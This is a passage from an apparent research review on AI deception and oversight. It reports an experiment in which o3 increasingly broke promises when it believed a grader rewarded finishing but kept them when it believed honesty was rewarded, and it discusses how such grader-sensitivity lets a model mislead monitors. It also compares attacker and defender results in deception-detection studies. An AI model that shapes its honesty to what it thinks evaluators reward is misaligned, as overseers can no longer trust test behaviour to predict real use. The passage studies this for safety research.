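| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
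|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The grader gap also grew during training across 14 coding tests, while the model's preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed relatively little. So the model was becoming more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

This is evidence of sensitivity to an evaluator, but not of a plan to deceive one. A model can do what it thinks a grader rewards without trying to mislead the grader. It may want approval for its own sake, or so that developers leave it free to pursue some other aim. Only the second motive involves the kind of plan that the formal models describe, and Højmark and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish the two. They also supplied the beliefs about the grader, so the experiment does not show how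 well a model could work out a grader's preferences on its own.

The effect on a monitor can be much the same either way. If the late version of o3 believed that an examiner rewarded honesty, it would keep its promise about nine times in ten. The examiner could then badly misjudge how it would behave in a job where it believed only results counted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that models sometimes recognise an evaluation, but it doesn't show how reliably they can tell tests from real use.

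### Does better theory of mind favour attack or defence?

One conjecture, described earlier, is that theory of mind helps defenders more than attackers, because recognising hostile intent is easier than sustaining a deception. Slater and colleagues offer some support for this. All the models they tested were better at giving characters true beliefs than false ones, which they consider a good sign for safety. But the advantage was smallest in the most capable model, GPT-5, at 8 percentage points, compared with 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41 for Claude Opus 4.1.

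Saad and colleagues instead expect an arms race like the one in Sarkadi's simulations, but they argue that a detector can stop at about the second level because people rarely reason further. That limit is reasonable for human deceivers, but AI systems may not share it.

Starace's results favour the attacker. The adversary did measurable harm even though the best classifiers identified only about half of the belief systems, so an attacker may not need an especially good theory of mind. A monitor deciding whether to trust an agent probably needs a more accurate picture than that. However, the harm was limited, and more than half of the agents still performed well.

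*Playing Along* suggests that attackers and defenders can both use the ability to mislead an observer, since the deceiver in the paper is the defender. Training also helped the defender more than new instructions helped the attacker. Against the bluffing attacker, the untrained Qwen model succeeded in 19.8% of hard cases, and the three trained versions in 34.4% to 45.8%.

That contest was unequal because only the deceiver was trained. In AVCORP, only the detector was trained, and it improved. Together, the results show that training helps whichever side receives it, but not which side would gain more if both improved. A fairer test would train deceivers and detectors against each other with the same resources, then measure whether deception became more or less successful.
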